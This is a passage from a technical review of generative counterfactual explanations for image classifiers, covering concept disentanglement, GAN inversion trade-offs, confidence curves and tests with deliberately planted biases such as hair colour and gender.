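| | 3D Shapes, without disentangler | 3D Shapes, DISSECT | SynthDerm, without disentangler | SynthDerm, DISSECT | CelebA, without disentangler | CelebA, DISSECT |
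|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept recognised (recall) | 30.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 74.6% | 15.2% | 96.1% |
| Correct side of the boundary | 99.7% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Correlation of requested and actual output | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| FID | not given | not given | 24.3 | 27.5 | 13.3 | 11.1 |

The disentangler makes the concepts much easier to tell apart, with little effect on image quality or on how well the images follow the request. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the disentangler directly trains the generator to produce recognisable concepts. The generator could also raise the score by adding a faint tint for one concept and not the other.

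The examples with known answers are more convincing. On 3D Shapes, one of DISSECT's concepts turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. Without the disentangler, both concepts made the same change. On SynthDerm, four of DISSECT's five concepts corresponded to colour, diameter, asymmetry and the border. The fifth mixed surgical markings with colour, so some entanglement remained even on simple drawings with known factors.

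Separating the concepts is also not enough by itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE with an extra term that encourages the classifier's output to depend on some of the latent variables. On 3D Shapes, the separate network recognised the model's concepts every time, but only half of the model's images fell on the correct side of the decision boundary, the rate expected by chance.

The disentangler's loss needs a carefully chosen weight. On CelebA, recall was 15.2% with a weight of 0, 82.4% with 0.1 and 97.7% with 1. With a weight of 10, the concepts were still easy to recognise, with recall at 97.2%, but the images no longer explained the classifier because the correlation between requested and actual outputs had fallen to 0.04. A network trained to spot generated images was also right 98% of the time at that weight.

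The user also has to choose K in advance. If K is smaller than the number of attributes the classifier uses, the generator has to combine some or leave them out. If K is too large, the disentangler still requires visible differences between concepts, so the generator may split one attribute into several or add something irrelevant. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that DISSECT may miss biases and that its concepts may not all be meaningful. Unlike Lang and colleagues with StylEx, they did not test whether people can recognise the concepts.

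### Why images alone cannot determine the attributes

All three methods face a mathematical objection. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot determine which code numbers correspond to the true attributes without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

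The simplest case has two independent Gaussian code numbers, with z₁ controlling the smile and z₂ the glasses. Define two new numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

These are also independent Gaussians with the same spread. A generator that takes u₁ and u₂ can produce the same faces with the same probabilities, but changing either number affects both the smile and the glasses. Training compares only images, so it cannot distinguish the two generators. Locatello and colleagues prove that such mixtures exist whenever there are at least two independent code numbers, Gaussian or not.

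Despite the theorem, practical methods could still work if their built-in assumptions happen to suit real images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods, including β-TCVAE, on seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. Settings that had worked best on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on another only 59.3% of the time. The researchers found no reliable way to tell a good training run from a bad one without labels.

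This problem affects DiVE most directly. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that the true code numbers cannot be identified in general, and they rely on β-TCVAE because it has performed competitively in practice. They cite Locatello and colleagues for this, but that study found no method consistently better than the others. Retraining the VAE with a different seed could therefore change DiVE's results considerably.

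The classifier can supply only some of the missing information. Suppose a classifier uses only the smile, so its logit is z₁, which is (u₁ + u₂)/√2 in the mixed coordinates. The diagonal of the Fisher matrix gives u₁ and u₂ the same influence, so sorting by influence cannot help. The off-diagonal entry shows that they act together, and clustering would put them in the same group. A perturbation can then raise both equally, which changes the smile without changing the glasses. This may be why clustering improved DiVE's results on the age classifier while sorting did not.

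If the classifier uses both attributes equally, with a logit of z₁ + z₂ = √2 · u₁, then u₁ alone determines the prediction in the mixed coordinates, and increasing it adds a smile and glasses together. By every measure based on the classifier's output, u₁ looks like an ideal attribute. The logit determines the direction in which the score rises, but not how to divide that direction into attributes a person would recognise.

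DISSECT has the same difficulty. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the classifier's probabilities and gradients as a new form of weak supervision, a partial substitute for labels, but do not prove that it is sufficient. The disentangler would accept one concept that adds only a smile and another that adds only glasses, but it would accept a smile with faint glasses and glasses with a faint smile equally well, because the two changes are still easy to tell apart.

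StylEx relies on the structure of its generator, in which each style coordinate acts on one channel. Replacing the coordinates with mixtures would generally require a different network, and in practice StyleGAN2 seems to learn fairly separate channels. The theorem does not apply directly, because the thousands of style coordinates are computed from only 512 numbers and so cannot be independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold in such cases. The support for StylEx is therefore empirical. On faces, the style coordinates scored well for disentanglement when measured against labelled attributes, and people could recognise the changes that AttFind selected.

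Similar checks are possible for DiVE and DISSECT if some labels or human judges are available. If not, training the generator several times with different seeds can show whether the same attributes reappear. For StylEx, each repetition could take another week on eight GPUs. An attribute that appears in only one run may still affect the classifier, but its boundaries probably depend more on that run than on the classifier.

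## How encoding a real image distorts the explanation

The methods described so far all work from a latent code, which for a real photograph has to come from inversion. The reconstruction G(E(x)) is rarely an exact copy. It may lack an earring or show a slightly different smile, and such a difference can change the classifier's output before the search begins. Comparing the photograph with the finished counterfactual therefore mixes the inversion error with the edit.

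### Encoders, optimization and both combined

An encoder predicts the code in a single pass. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, trained one on random codes and the images that StyleGAN2 makes from them, so the correct code was always available for comparison. The alternative is to treat the code as an unknown and solve, for each photograph,

min over z:  d(x, G(z))

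by gradient descent. This is the counterfactual search without its classifier term. It usually reproduces the photograph more closely than an encoder does, but it takes many steps and can end in a poor local minimum if it starts from a bad guess. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, add that an optimized code can end up anywhere in the latent space, including regions where later edits work badly. An encoder's codes stay closer together.

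Hybrid inversion starts from the encoder's code and optimizes it. Chai and colleagues ran 500 steps per image, which took 30 to 45 seconds on a V100 GPU, penalizing large moves away from the encoder's code. They also ran a smile classifier on the reconstructions. Its accuracy on the original photographs was 93.6%.

| Optimization steps after the encoder | 0 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
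| LPIPS distance from the photograph | 0.443 | 0.252 | 0.219 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| Accuracy of the smile classifier | 92.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Most of the benefit comes in the first 50 steps. After 250 steps the images still get closer to the photographs, but the classifier's accuracy no longer improves.

Deep generators are harder to invert. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried to recover the codes of images that a 15-layer Progressive GAN had itself produced, so a code that reproduced each image exactly had to exist. Optimizing the code directly failed to find it. An encoder trained in the ordinary way did only marginally better, and combining the two methods helped slightly more. A bad reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the generator cannot make an image, because the inversion may have missed the right code.

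### Which numbers to search over

In StyleGAN, one can search for the random code z or for the intermediate code w that the mapping network computes from z. The intermediate codes form the space W. Every layer normally receives the same w, but if each layer may receive a different vector, the space becomes W+. A generator of 1024-by-1024 images takes 18 of these vectors, each with 512 numbers, so a W+ code has 9,216 numbers.

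Tov and colleagues point out that the name W+ covers two freedoms. The vectors may differ from layer to layer, and they may be ones the mapping network would never produce. Both freedoms help to reproduce a photograph. But the generator was trained only on codes from the mapping network, with one vector for all layers, so it wasn't trained to produce sensible images from other codes.

A search can also skip the codes and adjust the feature maps, the grids of values that one layer passes to the next. Because these values have positions in the image, they can record exactly where an earring hangs. A layer with 512 channels on a 64-by-64 grid passes on about 2.1 million values, more than ten times the number of pixel values in a 256-by-256 colour image. That many values can store almost a direct copy of a photograph, which makes reconstruction easy but gives little assurance that changing the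 values will produce another realistic photograph.

### Faithful reconstructions and editable codes

Tov and colleagues call this conflict the distortion–editability trade-off. Distortion is the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, and editability is how well edits work on the code. To measure the trade-off, they built an encoder called e4e ("encoder for editing") that stays close to W. It predicts one vector for all layers plus an offset for each layer after the first. The offsets stay at zero for the first 20,000 training steps, and then another one begins training every 2,000 steps. A penalty keeps the offsets small. A discriminator also learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from the mapping network's, which pushes the encoder to produce vectors like those the generator has seen.

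In a user study comparing e4e with the same encoder trained for reconstruction alone, 87 people saw pairs of images and chose the more realistic one.

| | Reconstruction only | e4e |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the layer vectors, faces | 324.76 | 20.18 |
| LPIPS from the photograph, faces | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS from the photograph, horses | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Reconstruction preferred, faces | 43.67% | 56.33% |
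| Reconstruction preferred, horses | 6.50% | 93.50% |
| Edited image preferred, faces | 14.33% | 85.67% |
| Edited image preferred, horses | 13.50% | 86.50% |

On faces, people had only a slight preference between the reconstructions, but they very strongly preferred e4e's images after editing. A latent code can therefore reconstruct an image well and still produce poor edits. FID did not reflect the preference for e4e's edited faces, which scored worse, at 81.08 against 62.46.

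The users judged realism, which is what a photo editor needs, but explaining a classifier has different requirements. In one example, the reconstruction-only encoder kept a white horse's saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head, while e4e produced a better head but was less faithful to the original image. For a classifier that distinguishes ridden horses from loose ones, a missing saddle would distort the explanation far more than an unrealistic head.

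Tov and colleagues also tested whether an edit can be undone. They encoded a photograph, edited the code, generated an image from it, encoded that image and reversed the edit. With a perfect encoder, the final code would equal the first. For faces, the average distance between the two codes was 54.67 with the reconstruction-only encoder and 22.32 with e4e. Some of this improvement may only reflect that e4e's codes lie closer together, because the measure is a plain distance between codes.

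Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, avoid choosing between the two by changing the generator. They first optimize a code in W for 450 steps, which gives an editable code but a rough likeness. They then freeze this code, the pivot, and adjust the generator's weights for another 350 steps until the pivot reproduces the photograph. On the first 1,000 test images from CelebA-HQ they obtained these results, where identity is the similarity computed by a face-recognition network:

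| | e4e | Optimized in W | Optimized in W+ | Pivotal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS from the photograph | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Identity, reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Head rotation from the same edit | 14.6° | 15.0° | 11.15° | 14.86° |
| Identity after a rotation of 10° | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The same movement in latent space turns the head about a quarter less in W+ than in W, which is partly why edits in W+ preserve identity. When every method turns the head by 10 degrees, pivotal tuning's lead over W+ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. Tuning clearly gives the best reconstruction, but much of that advantage disappears when the head is turned.

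### Objects that vanish

No choice of code helps if the generator never learned to draw something. To find out what is missing, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. They then compared how much area each class covers. They summarize the differences in the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

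‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½ )

Here μ_g and μ_t hold the average area of each object class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those areas. The formula is the same as for the FID but uses object areas instead of Inception features, so one can trace a bad score to particular objects. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (an older GAN), 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two random samples of real bedrooms.

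The Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and the one trained on bedrooms generated too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. Even StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Rarity does not fully explain these gaps, because the church model generated too few people but did generate fountains, which are less common in the photographs.

These statistics describe the whole collection. To see what happens to one photograph, Bau and colleagues needed an inversion reliable enough that they could blame the generator for what was missing. Their layer-wise method makes the problem easier by inverting only the later part of the network:

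1. For each layer of the generator, train a small network that undoes it. Chain these networks into one encoder and fine-tune it as a whole.
2. Encode the photograph to get a first guess at its code.
3. Pass this code through the first few layers to get a set of features.
4. Adjust these features until the remaining layers reproduce the photograph as closely as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the first guess.

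The early layers only restrict which features reach the later ones, so if the later layers cannot produce an object from any features, the whole generator cannot produce it. The method almost perfectly recovered 100 images that the generator had made.

When real photographs were encoded, the generator left out difficult objects altogether rather than drawing them badly. A large human figure in front of a church disappeared, and the generator filled the gap with the surrounding scene. With photographs from outside the training set, the generator also replaced objects with ones resembling those in its training images. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

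The evidence does not quite establish that the generator cannot draw these objects. The penalty in step 4 keeps the search near the encoder's guess, so suitable features might exist farther away. The test with near-perfect results also used generated images, for which a suitable code always exists. This hardly matters for explaining a classifier, because the object is missing from the reconstruction either way. The reconstruction still looks like an ordinary church, so the user has no sign that anything is missing.

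### Which photographs invert badly

Chai and colleagues ranked their StyleGAN2 reconstructions by LPIPS. The worst face reconstructions came from images with text, large headwear or objects that were not part of a face. The difficult cat and car photographs had detailed textures, complicated backgrounds or unusual poses. Face paint and hands caused similar problems for the methods that Roich and colleagues compared with pivotal tuning.

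Preparing the images helps. For example, cats were reconstructed better when the crop centred on the face instead of the body. But the car reconstructions did not preserve make and model, so Chai and colleagues replaced the original 196 fine-grained labels with three broad types. An explanation of a classifier that recognises car models would have failed with this generator at the encoding step, before any search began.

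The effect on predictions depends strongly on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.04% on the test images to 84.68% on their reconstructions, so inversion turned at least one correct prediction in ten into a wrong one. The smile classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.4%, but more predictions may have changed, because new errors can be offset by corrected ones. The share of predictions that changed could be as low as 0.2%, if every misclassified photograph was also misclassified after reconstruction, or as high as 13%, if none was. An audit therefore needs to compare the predictions for each image and its reconstruction.

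### Splitting the change in the prediction

The explanation compares the photograph x with the counterfactual G(z′), but the search started at G(E(x)). The total change in the classifier's output therefore has two parts:

f(x) − f(G(z′)) = [ f(x) − f(G(E(x))) ] + [ f(G(E(x))) − f(G(z′)) ]

The first bracket is the effect of inversion, and the second is the effect of the edit. Suppose a smile classifier assigns a probability of 0.92 to a photograph, 0.70 to its reconstruction and 0.40 to the counterfactual.

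| | Photograph | Reconstruction | Counterfactual | Inversion part | Edit part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.22 (42%) | 0.30 (58%) |
| Logit | 2.44 | 0.85 | −0.41 | 1.59 (56%) | 1.25 (44%) |

Inversion accounts for 42% of the drop in probability from 0.92 to 0.40, and 56% of the drop in the logit, but a reader who sees only the first and last images would attribute the whole drop to the edit. The two shares differ because the sigmoid flattens towards 1. Neither is the correct one, and the three outputs, for the original, reconstructed and edited images, are more useful than a percentage.

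Percentages also stop making sense when inversion and the edit change the score in opposite directions. If the smile classifier gives the photograph 0.80, the reconstruction 0.90 and the counterfactual 0.40, inversion accounts for −25% of the change and the edit for 125%, because the edit has to undo the increase caused by inversion.

The inversion part can be small even when the reconstruction changes the evidence the classifier uses. Suppose the encoder blurs the teeth, which lowers the logit by 1, and lifts the cheeks, which raises it by 1. The classifier's output stays at 0.92, but the teeth now contribute less to it and the cheeks contribute more. The search may then lower the cheeks, although the classifier's decision about the photograph depended on the teeth.

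### How the explanation goes wrong

Sometimes the reconstruction alone changes the class. Suppose a photograph scores 0.60 for "smiling" and its reconstruction scores 0.45. A search towards "not smiling" that stops at the first image with the new label would end before its first step and return the reconstruction as the counterfactual. A table of success rates would count this as a success with an unusually small edit. The figures in the xGEM paper show each photograph, its reconstruction and the traversal. But Joshi and colleagues note that they chose these examples partly by the confidence of the reconstructed image, so the figures don't show how often the reconstruction fails.

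The reconstruction can also remove the features the classifier relied on before the search starts. If a classifier labels a church photograph "wedding" because of the people outside, and the reconstruction leaves them out, the search can change the sky or the stonework but cannot reveal that the people mattered. The retinal scans in the previous section are the extreme case, because the ordinary generator produced only scans that the classifier labeled healthy.

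Encoding an image is especially likely to remove faint evidence that the classifier used. Chai and colleagues attacked a smile classifier with three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and in each case inverting the attacked photographs restored much of the lost accuracy. Inversion is useful as a defence because it removes the pattern that caused the wrong prediction. But a traversal would then start from an image that the classifier labels correctly, and might give a sensible account of smiles without showing what caused the original prediction.

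In other cases, a visible difference comes from the encoder and is not evidence about the classifier. If the encoder drops a necklace, the counterfactual will lack it, and a viewer may conclude that the classifier uses necklaces. Automated checks with an oracle classifier can produce the same error. If inversion has already changed a person's perceived gender, comparing the oracle's outputs on the photograph and the counterfactual will wrongly attribute that change to the target classifier. Blurry VAE reconstructions, probably the reason xGEM scores 0% on face verification, can also mislead in this way.

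### Using the reconstruction as the baseline

The easiest remedy is to show the reconstruction beside the counterfactual and compare the two. Both images come from the same generator, so a necklace that the encoder dropped is missing from both, and its absence no longer looks like part of the edit.

This does not fully separate the two effects if the search, like xGEM's, includes a term for distance from the photograph. That term pulls the code towards a better reconstruction while the classifier term pulls it towards the new class. The necklace might reappear during the search and look like evidence for "not smiling". Completing the inversion before the search, or measuring distance from the reconstruction instead, can prevent this. Running the same search without the classifier term would show which changes only improve the reconstruction.

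Even a clean comparison explains the classifier's prediction for the reconstruction rather than for the original photograph. Reporting the output for the reconstruction as well, which takes one extra pass, helps readers judge how far the explanation might apply to the photograph. If the output is 0.92 for the photograph and 0.91 for the reconstruction, the explanation plausibly applies to both, although errors may have cancelled out. If the outputs are 0.92 and 0.70, a large part of the prediction for the photograph remains unexplained. If they are 0.60 and 0.45, the classifier no longer predicts "smiling" for the reconstruction, so the comparison can't explain that prediction.

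Discarding photographs whose classifier output changes by more than, say, 0.05 after reconstruction would leave a sample that no longer represents the people the classifier is used on. If large headwear is reconstructed badly, an audit might exclude most of the people who wear headscarves and so miss any fault in how the classifier treats headscarves. The results should therefore report how many photographs were rejected in each group.

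### Matching the classifier's output

The KL loss in *Explaining in Style* trains StylEx to keep the classifier's output the same on the reconstruction as on the original image, which directly targets the inversion part of the split. But the loss constrains only the output, and the classifier may base it on different features of the image.

StylEx's generator also receives f(x) as an input. Given a score of 0.9 for disease on a retinal scan, it can draw a typical lesion in a typical place, even if the encoder did not record the lesion in that scan. The KL loss and the inversion part of the split would both be close to zero. The pixel and LPIPS losses penalize this substitution only weakly when the lesion is small. Comparing the lesion's location in the photograph and the reconstruction would be a better check than comparing the classifier's outputs alone.

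### Tuning the generator to one photograph

Pivotal tuning restores visible details such as face paint, and a counterfactual search could start from the pivot and use the tuned generator. Roich and colleagues tested pivotal tuning with ready-made edits for attributes such as pose, age and smiles, so how well it works with a classifier-guided search is an open question.

The reconstruction loss compares images by LPIPS and squared pixel error but leaves out the classifier f, so the reconstruction may still lack a faint pattern that affects f's output. Adding a term for f would address this, but tuning millions of weights with the classifier's gradient to fit a single image also makes it easy to match the output with an adversarial texture.

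Tuning can also disturb other parts of the latent space. When Roich and colleagues tuned one generator to 12 people, images from unrelated codes developed artifacts and changed identity. They reduce this by sampling codes at a distance of 30 from the pivot and penalizing any difference between the tuned and original generators' images at those codes. This keeps the disturbance local, but if a search moves far from the pivot, the tuned generator could produce images like the original's, without the details that tuning restored.

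The whole procedure takes up to three minutes per portrait on one GPU, or up to 500 hours for 10,000 portraits. Tuning also gives each portrait its own generator, so if one person's counterfactual shows a closed mouth and another's shows lowered cheeks, some of that difference may come from the tuning.

### Adding back what inversion lost

Another option is to save the residual, r = x − G(E(x)), and add it to every image in the traversal, so the counterfactual becomes G(z′) + r. With no edit, this equals the photograph, so the inversion part of the split is zero. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use a correction with the same property in their conditional VAE, but theirs rescales the residual at each pixel.

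To find a change that is large enough for the photograph, the search has to include the residual by running the classifier on G(z) + r at every step. In the example with outputs of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.40, the edit lowered the logit by 1.25. If the logit were a linear function of the pixels, applying the same edit to the photograph would lower its logit from 2.44 to 1.19, which is a probability of 0.77, and the classifier would still label the face "smiling". The original search stopped too early because inversion had already caused more than half of the total drop in the logit.

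The residual stays where it was while the face moves. If the head turns, a necklace in the residual stays in its old position, and the edges of the old face remain faintly visible. Even when the edit is a smaller movement, such as removing a smile, the residual may contain the edges of teeth that the generator failed to reproduce, and adding them to a closed mouth restores evidence for the old class. The sum of the edited image and the residual is also outside the generator's range, so it may not look like a real photograph. Adding the residual works best for small changes that leave shapes in place, such as a change of hair colour.

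### Editing the feature maps

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) keeps more detail by making the final edit in StyleGAN2's feature maps. The method works on two sets of medical images, such as brain scans with and without tumours.

1. Encode each scan in W+. For their 256-by-256 images this gives 14 vectors of 512 numbers.
2. Split the code into a common part, which should describe what both sets share, and a salient part, which should describe what is particular to one set.
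3. Exchange the salient parts of a healthy scan and a tumour scan, and keep the common parts.
4. Compute how the exchange changes the generator's features at an intermediate layer.
5. Give this change, together with the features of the source scan, to an adapter network. The adapter returns new features, and the rest of the generator turns them into the finished image.

Separating the common and salient parts in step 2 is difficult. When the model was trained with reconstruction losses alone, a classifier recognised only 53.5% of the exchanged brain scans as the intended class. Adding a discriminator that predicts which set an image came from, given its common part, raised this to 63.8%. The largest gain, to 93.9%, came from adding a network that predicts the salient part from the common part and training the rest of the model to make those predictions fail.

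The table shows what the feature-map step adds. PSNR measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original image, and a rise of 10 dB means the squared error falls to a tenth. The PSNR values are for the first set in each pair.

| | PSNR without features | PSNR with features | Intended class without features | Intended class with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, healthy and tumour | 24.03 | 38.19 | 93.9% | 91.4% |
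| Two types of white blood cell | 22.35 | 41.99 | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Retinal scans, two diseases | 26.50 | 38.09 | 87.6% | 86.3% |

For healthy brain scans, the squared error fell by a factor of about 26, while the share of successful exchanges fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between faithfulness and editing remains, but it was mild in these tests.

The PSNR figures, however, describe scans that the method returns unedited. By the printed formulas, the adapter takes its source features for an edit from the W+ reconstruction instead of the original scan. Training also pushes the edited image towards the ordinary W+ exchange, which lacks the recovered detail. Measured quality improved much less for edited scans than for reconstructions. The FID of reconstructed healthy scans fell from 44.46 to 2.64, while that of healthy scans with an added tumour fell from 37.10 to 25.17.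 A fine structure that survives reconstruction may therefore still be missing from the counterfactual, and a reader who compares it with the original scan can still mistake the lost detail for part of the edit.

The method also leaves out the target classifier. He and Gori intend this, because they want counterfactuals that a classifier's biases cannot distort, but someone auditing the classifier is looking for those biases. Suppose a tumour classifier relies on a scanner mark that accompanied tumours in its training data. If the mark is absent from the scans used to train the generator, the exchange adds a tumour without the mark. If the mark appears in those scans mainly with tumours, the exchange may add it even for a classifier that ignores it. In both cases the image reflects the difference between the two sets of scans, regardless of the classifier's boundary.

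A gradient search directly over the feature maps could bring the classifier back into the process, but it would have more values to adjust than the image has pixels. The search would therefore have much of the freedom of a pixel search, and adversarial patterns could return along with the lost detail.

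## Reading the decision boundary from confidence curves and planted biases

Running the target classifier on every image in a traversal, rather than only on the final counterfactual, shows how the prediction changes along the path. The resulting confidence curve shows where the path crosses the decision boundary, but not which visual change moved the prediction. To test whether traversals can reveal that change, researchers have used them on classifiers with deliberately planted biases.

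### What a confidence curve measures

Joshi and colleagues draw these curves for xGEM. They plot the classifier's confidence against the distance d between the first reconstruction and each later image, then fit a logistic function. For a curve that rises towards the target class, it is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d − d₀)))

The probability reaches one half at distance d₀, and k sets the steepness. At d₀, the probability rises by k/4 per unit of distance.

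Fitting this function assumes that the logit increases linearly, as k(d − d₀). Suppose two smile classifiers both give a portrait a logit of −5, a probability of 0.7%, but one has k = 0.5 and d₀ = 10 and the other has k = 1 and d₀ = 5. The second classifier's prediction flips after half as much change to the image.

Both k and d₀ describe only one path, and a different search might cross the boundary sooner. A different measure of image distance would also change both values. The logistic formula fits some curves badly, because Theobald and colleagues found probabilities that rose and fell several times between handwritten digits, and no single logistic curve can follow that pattern.

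### Two networks during training

Joshi and colleagues used the curves to compare a ResNet with a smaller, four-layer convolutional network. Both learned to tell black hair from blond in CelebA photographs, and the researchers ran xGEM on the same faces at several stages of training.

The confidence curves generally became steeper as the networks improved. At similar overall accuracy, the smaller network's boundary lay closer to the example faces, so a smaller change was enough to alter its prediction. At first, the smaller network also mislabelled one blond person with high confidence, but it later learned the correct label. The images on the way to the boundary differed noticeably between the two networks, even at similar accuracy.

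Joshi and colleagues then fitted curves for about 4,000 faces and plotted the distributions of k and d₀ by hair colour and gender. The ResNet's steepness was more uniform across faces at different distances from the boundary. In both networks, d₀ was small for blond men, so relatively little change made the classifier label their hair "black". This comparison relies on reading histograms by eye, so it is better for suggesting which group to examine than for measuring a difference.

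The usual check on a classifier's confidence is a reliability diagram. It groups real images by predicted probability and shows how often the prediction is right in each group. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the faces it rates 80% likely to have black hair do have it.

Confidence curves add information about distance that a reliability diagram lacks. Doubling every logit of a classifier doesn't change its predicted labels or, along a given path, d₀. But it doubles k and makes the probabilities more extreme, which changes the reliability diagram. The diagram therefore can't be used to find d₀, while k partly reflects the overconfidence that the diagram measures. The diagram also requires true labels, which the curve doesn't.

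### A planted link between hair colour and gender

For their main test of bias detection, Joshi and colleagues trained two ResNets to classify hair as black or blond. They trained the ordinary one on all CelebA faces with either hair colour, and the biased one on only black-haired men and blond women, so it could use gender as a shortcut.

They ran xGEM on both and used an oracle classifier to check the perceived gender in each counterfactual. Their confounding metric is the share of counterfactuals whose perceived gender differs from that of the original person. (The printed formula divides an average by the number of images a second time, but the reported values are plain shares.)

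The oracle's gender predictions must not depend on hair colour, or a change of hair alone could register as a change of gender. Joshi and colleagues therefore required the oracle to have the same error rates for black-haired and blond people. Their first version missed 0.2% of one gender among black-haired people and 1.8% among blond people. They adjusted it until both rates were 1.8%, which made it slightly less accurate but fairer as a measuring instrument. In a test on tissue images with a planted link between disease and hospital, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) instead trains its oracle on the full dataset, where the link is absent.

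Perceived gender changed in 17.0% of counterfactuals for the ordinary classifier and 43.2% for the biased one:

| Share with changed perceived gender | Ordinary classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| Everyone | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The breakdown by group is more convincing than the total because the large increases occur in exactly the two groups where the planted shortcut should cause them. If a classifier associates blond hair with women, changing hair from black to blond should make men look more female, and changing it from blond to black should make women look more male. The shortcut gives no reason for gender to change when a black-haired woman becomes blond or a blond man becomes black-haired.

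The ordinary classifier's 45.5% for black-haired men is harder to interpret. The table's averages imply that these men made up about a third of the sample but about 85% of that classifier's gender changes. An auditor who had only this classifier might report a severe gender bias. Some bias is plausible because most blond people in CelebA's standard training set are labelled female, as Joshi and colleagues note in the later REVISE paper. But the VAE was trained on the same faces, so it could link blond hair with women regardless of the classifier.

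One figure caption in the xGEM paper describes the ordinary classifier as the biased one, contrary to the text and tables. The REVISE paper repeats the experiment and its caption agrees with the text, so the earlier caption is almost certainly a mistake. The xGEM paper also reports that the biased classifier's counterfactuals changed the background more than the hair, which a metric for gender alone would not detect.

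The researchers know what correlation they planted in the training data, but not how strongly the classifier adopted it. The biased classifier was 91.6% accurate on the ordinary validation set, compared with 99.3% for the other. Given the mix of people implied by the table, a classifier that used only gender would be right about 68% of the time. So the biased classifier must still have relied heavily on hair, and 43.2% is not the fraction of its decisions that depend on gender.

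The design remains in use. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) plants the same link between hair colour and gender in CelebA to test a newer method.

### A classifier that saw only men smile

Singla and colleagues ran a similar test of Progressive Exaggeration. They trained one smile classifier on data in which every smiling person was a man and another on data balanced by gender. For each classifier, they generated images with a requested smile probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 and used an oracle to classify the gender of the person in each image.

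For the biased classifier, perceived gender changed in 12% of images when the target was "smiling" and 35% when it was "not smiling". For the balanced classifier, the figures were 7% and 8%. The method therefore revealed the bias much more clearly when the target was "not smiling". In that case, 82% of the biased classifier's images looked female, compared with 53% for the balanced one. When the target was "smiling", 52% looked male, compared with 48%.

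*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* repeats the test with DiVE and a version of xGEM that uses DiVE's architecture. It also estimates the classifiers' actual bias from the gap between their accuracy for men and for women. The table compares this gap with the share of counterfactuals whose perceived gender changed.

| | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM | DiVE | Accuracy gap, in points |
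|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "smiling", biased | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75 |
| Target "smiling", balanced | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4 |
| Target "not smiling", biased | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67 |
| Target "not smiling", balanced | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0 |

Every method shows more gender changes for the biased classifier, but no method comes close to the accuracy gap. Rodríguez and colleagues treat that gap as the ground truth that the other columns should match. The gap is a useful check that the planted bias took hold, which it clearly did, but the two quantities are not on the same scale. A classifier can be far less accurate for women and still be easier to sway with a smile than with a change of gender. In that case, a search for a small change should usually leave gender alone.

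The difference between the two classifiers is easier to interpret. For "smiling" it is 5 points with Progressive Exaggeration, 16 with xGEM and 12 with DiVE. For "not smiling" it is 27, 18 and 29, respectively. xGEM's figures for the biased classifier are high partly because it tends to change gender anyway, since it also has the highest figures for the balanced classifier.

They also report that 89% of DiVE's "smiling" counterfactuals for the biased classifier looked male, but only 22% of the counterfactuals changed gender, so at least 67% must have started as men. The test counts only successful counterfactuals, and a classifier that associates smiles with men is probably easier to switch to "smiling" when the face is male. The share that changed gender is therefore better evidence of bias than the final share of men.

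### Whether people notice the bias

An auditor often won't have an oracle for every attribute that might matter and will look at the images directly. In their third human task, Singla and colleagues showed online workers 200 series of images for the biased smile classifier and 200 for the balanced one. Workers chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing in each series, and a majority vote again decided the answer.

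Singla and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.75% under the heading of bias detection, but they counted "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so a worker who never noticed any bias would have scored 100%. Workers chose "smile" for 100% of the balanced classifier's series and 87.5% of the biased classifier's, which average to 93.75%.

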